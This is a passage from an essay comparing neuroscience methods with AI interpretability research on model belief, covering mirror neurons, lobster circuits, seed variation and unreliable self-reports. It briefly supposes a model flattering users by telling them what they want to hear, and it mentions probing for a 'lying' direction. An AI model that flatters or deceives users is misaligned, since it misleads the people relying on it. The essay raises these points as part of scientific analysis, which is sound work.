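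A second example from Krakauer and colleagues, mirror neurons, is closer to the question of belief. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual do the same. Some researchers concluded that they let the monkey understand the other's intentions. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had tested separately whether the monkey understood anything. Similarly, a direction that is active both when a model lies and when it reads about someone lying would not by itself show that the model recognises that person's intention to deceive.

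### Easier to examine, harder to generalise about

Artificial neural networks have large advantages over brains as objects of study. According to Scientific American, even the best recordings of thousands of neurons cover far less than an entire nervous system, so neuroscientists have to generalise from partial observations. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, copy a model exactly, rerun it from the same state and change a single number.

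Interpretability researchers can train the same model again from a new seed, which is their most useful advantage in looking for a general law. Neuroscientists can't do the same with an animal. Prinz and colleagues had to rely on simulations to find out how many circuits could produce the lobster's rhythm, which left room to doubt that real lobsters vary so much. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of a small transformer and compared their attention heads directly. Doing this with the largest models would be extremely expensive, so the best evidence about variation comes from models much less capable than the ones developers most want to understand.

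In other ways, brains are easier to generalise about than AI models. Lobsters differ in the strengths of their connections, but they inherit the same basic wiring. Scientists can identify the second type of neuron in Prinz and colleagues' circuit in every lobster, so they know which cells to compare. Attention heads have no such identity across separately trained models, which may not even contain the same circuits.

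Common ancestry also helps scientists extend their results to new animals. Ding and colleagues recorded from 14 mice for their main analysis, and scientists can reasonably expect similar results from other mice because mice share most of their genes and develop in much the same way. Separately trained models share only their design, data and training method, and a developer can change any of these in the next version. Large models are also few, and they reflect commercial decisions about what to build.

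A model can also change a great deal after its initial training, as emergent misalignment shows, whereas learning changes a person's brain without normally giving them a different character. A language model can switch between many characters in a single conversation, so researchers have to ask which character's belief they are measuring. Researchers scanning a person's brain seldom face this question.

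Neuroscientists can ask people what they believe, and this is the most important difference for a law about belief. People's reports on simple matters are good enough to check a brain measurement against, even though people sometimes lie or misjudge themselves. Models' own reports are a much weaker check, for the reasons Keeling and Street gave.

Animals can't report their beliefs either, but scientists know a lot about what animals need to do to survive. This helped them recognise that a small distortion in an electric fish's electric field could mean prey was nearby. For language models, the nearest equivalent Friedman and Duede offer is conversation, where success often means producing something the user values. But a model could meet that standard by telling users what they want to hear, so the standard doesn't separate belief from flattery.

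### Which inferences carry over

Warnings carry over from neuroscience more easily than discoveries do, because a single wrong answer is enough to show that a method is unreliable if the reasons for the error could apply elsewhere. Poldrack's argument follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any system. Prinz and colleagues' simulations show that circuits with the same output can have very different parts, and the chip example shows that removing a component can give a false impression of its function. Neither finding depends on properties unique to living tissue.

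The lobster simulations are a reason for caution, but they don't show how much language models vary. Researchers can learn that, and so how serious the problem will be, only by comparing models. The failure to explain a roundworm from its wiring also doesn't mean that interpretability will fail, since researchers can do many experiments on an artificial neural network that are impossible on a worm.

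Before applying a discovery about brains to models, or the reverse, researchers need a reason to expect the same result in both. In early vision, natural images provide that reason, and scientists have examined both networks and mice. For belief, human language might provide it, because models learn from what people write, but learning to predict what people say about their beliefs does not require storing beliefs as a brain does. If neuroscientists found a brain state that reliably accompanied belief in people, the finding would justify looking for something similar in models, but it would not be evidence that models have it.

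Models also lack the shared ancestry of mice, so before extending a result from a dozen models to another, researchers have to establish which features of the design and training the result depends on and check that the new model shares them.
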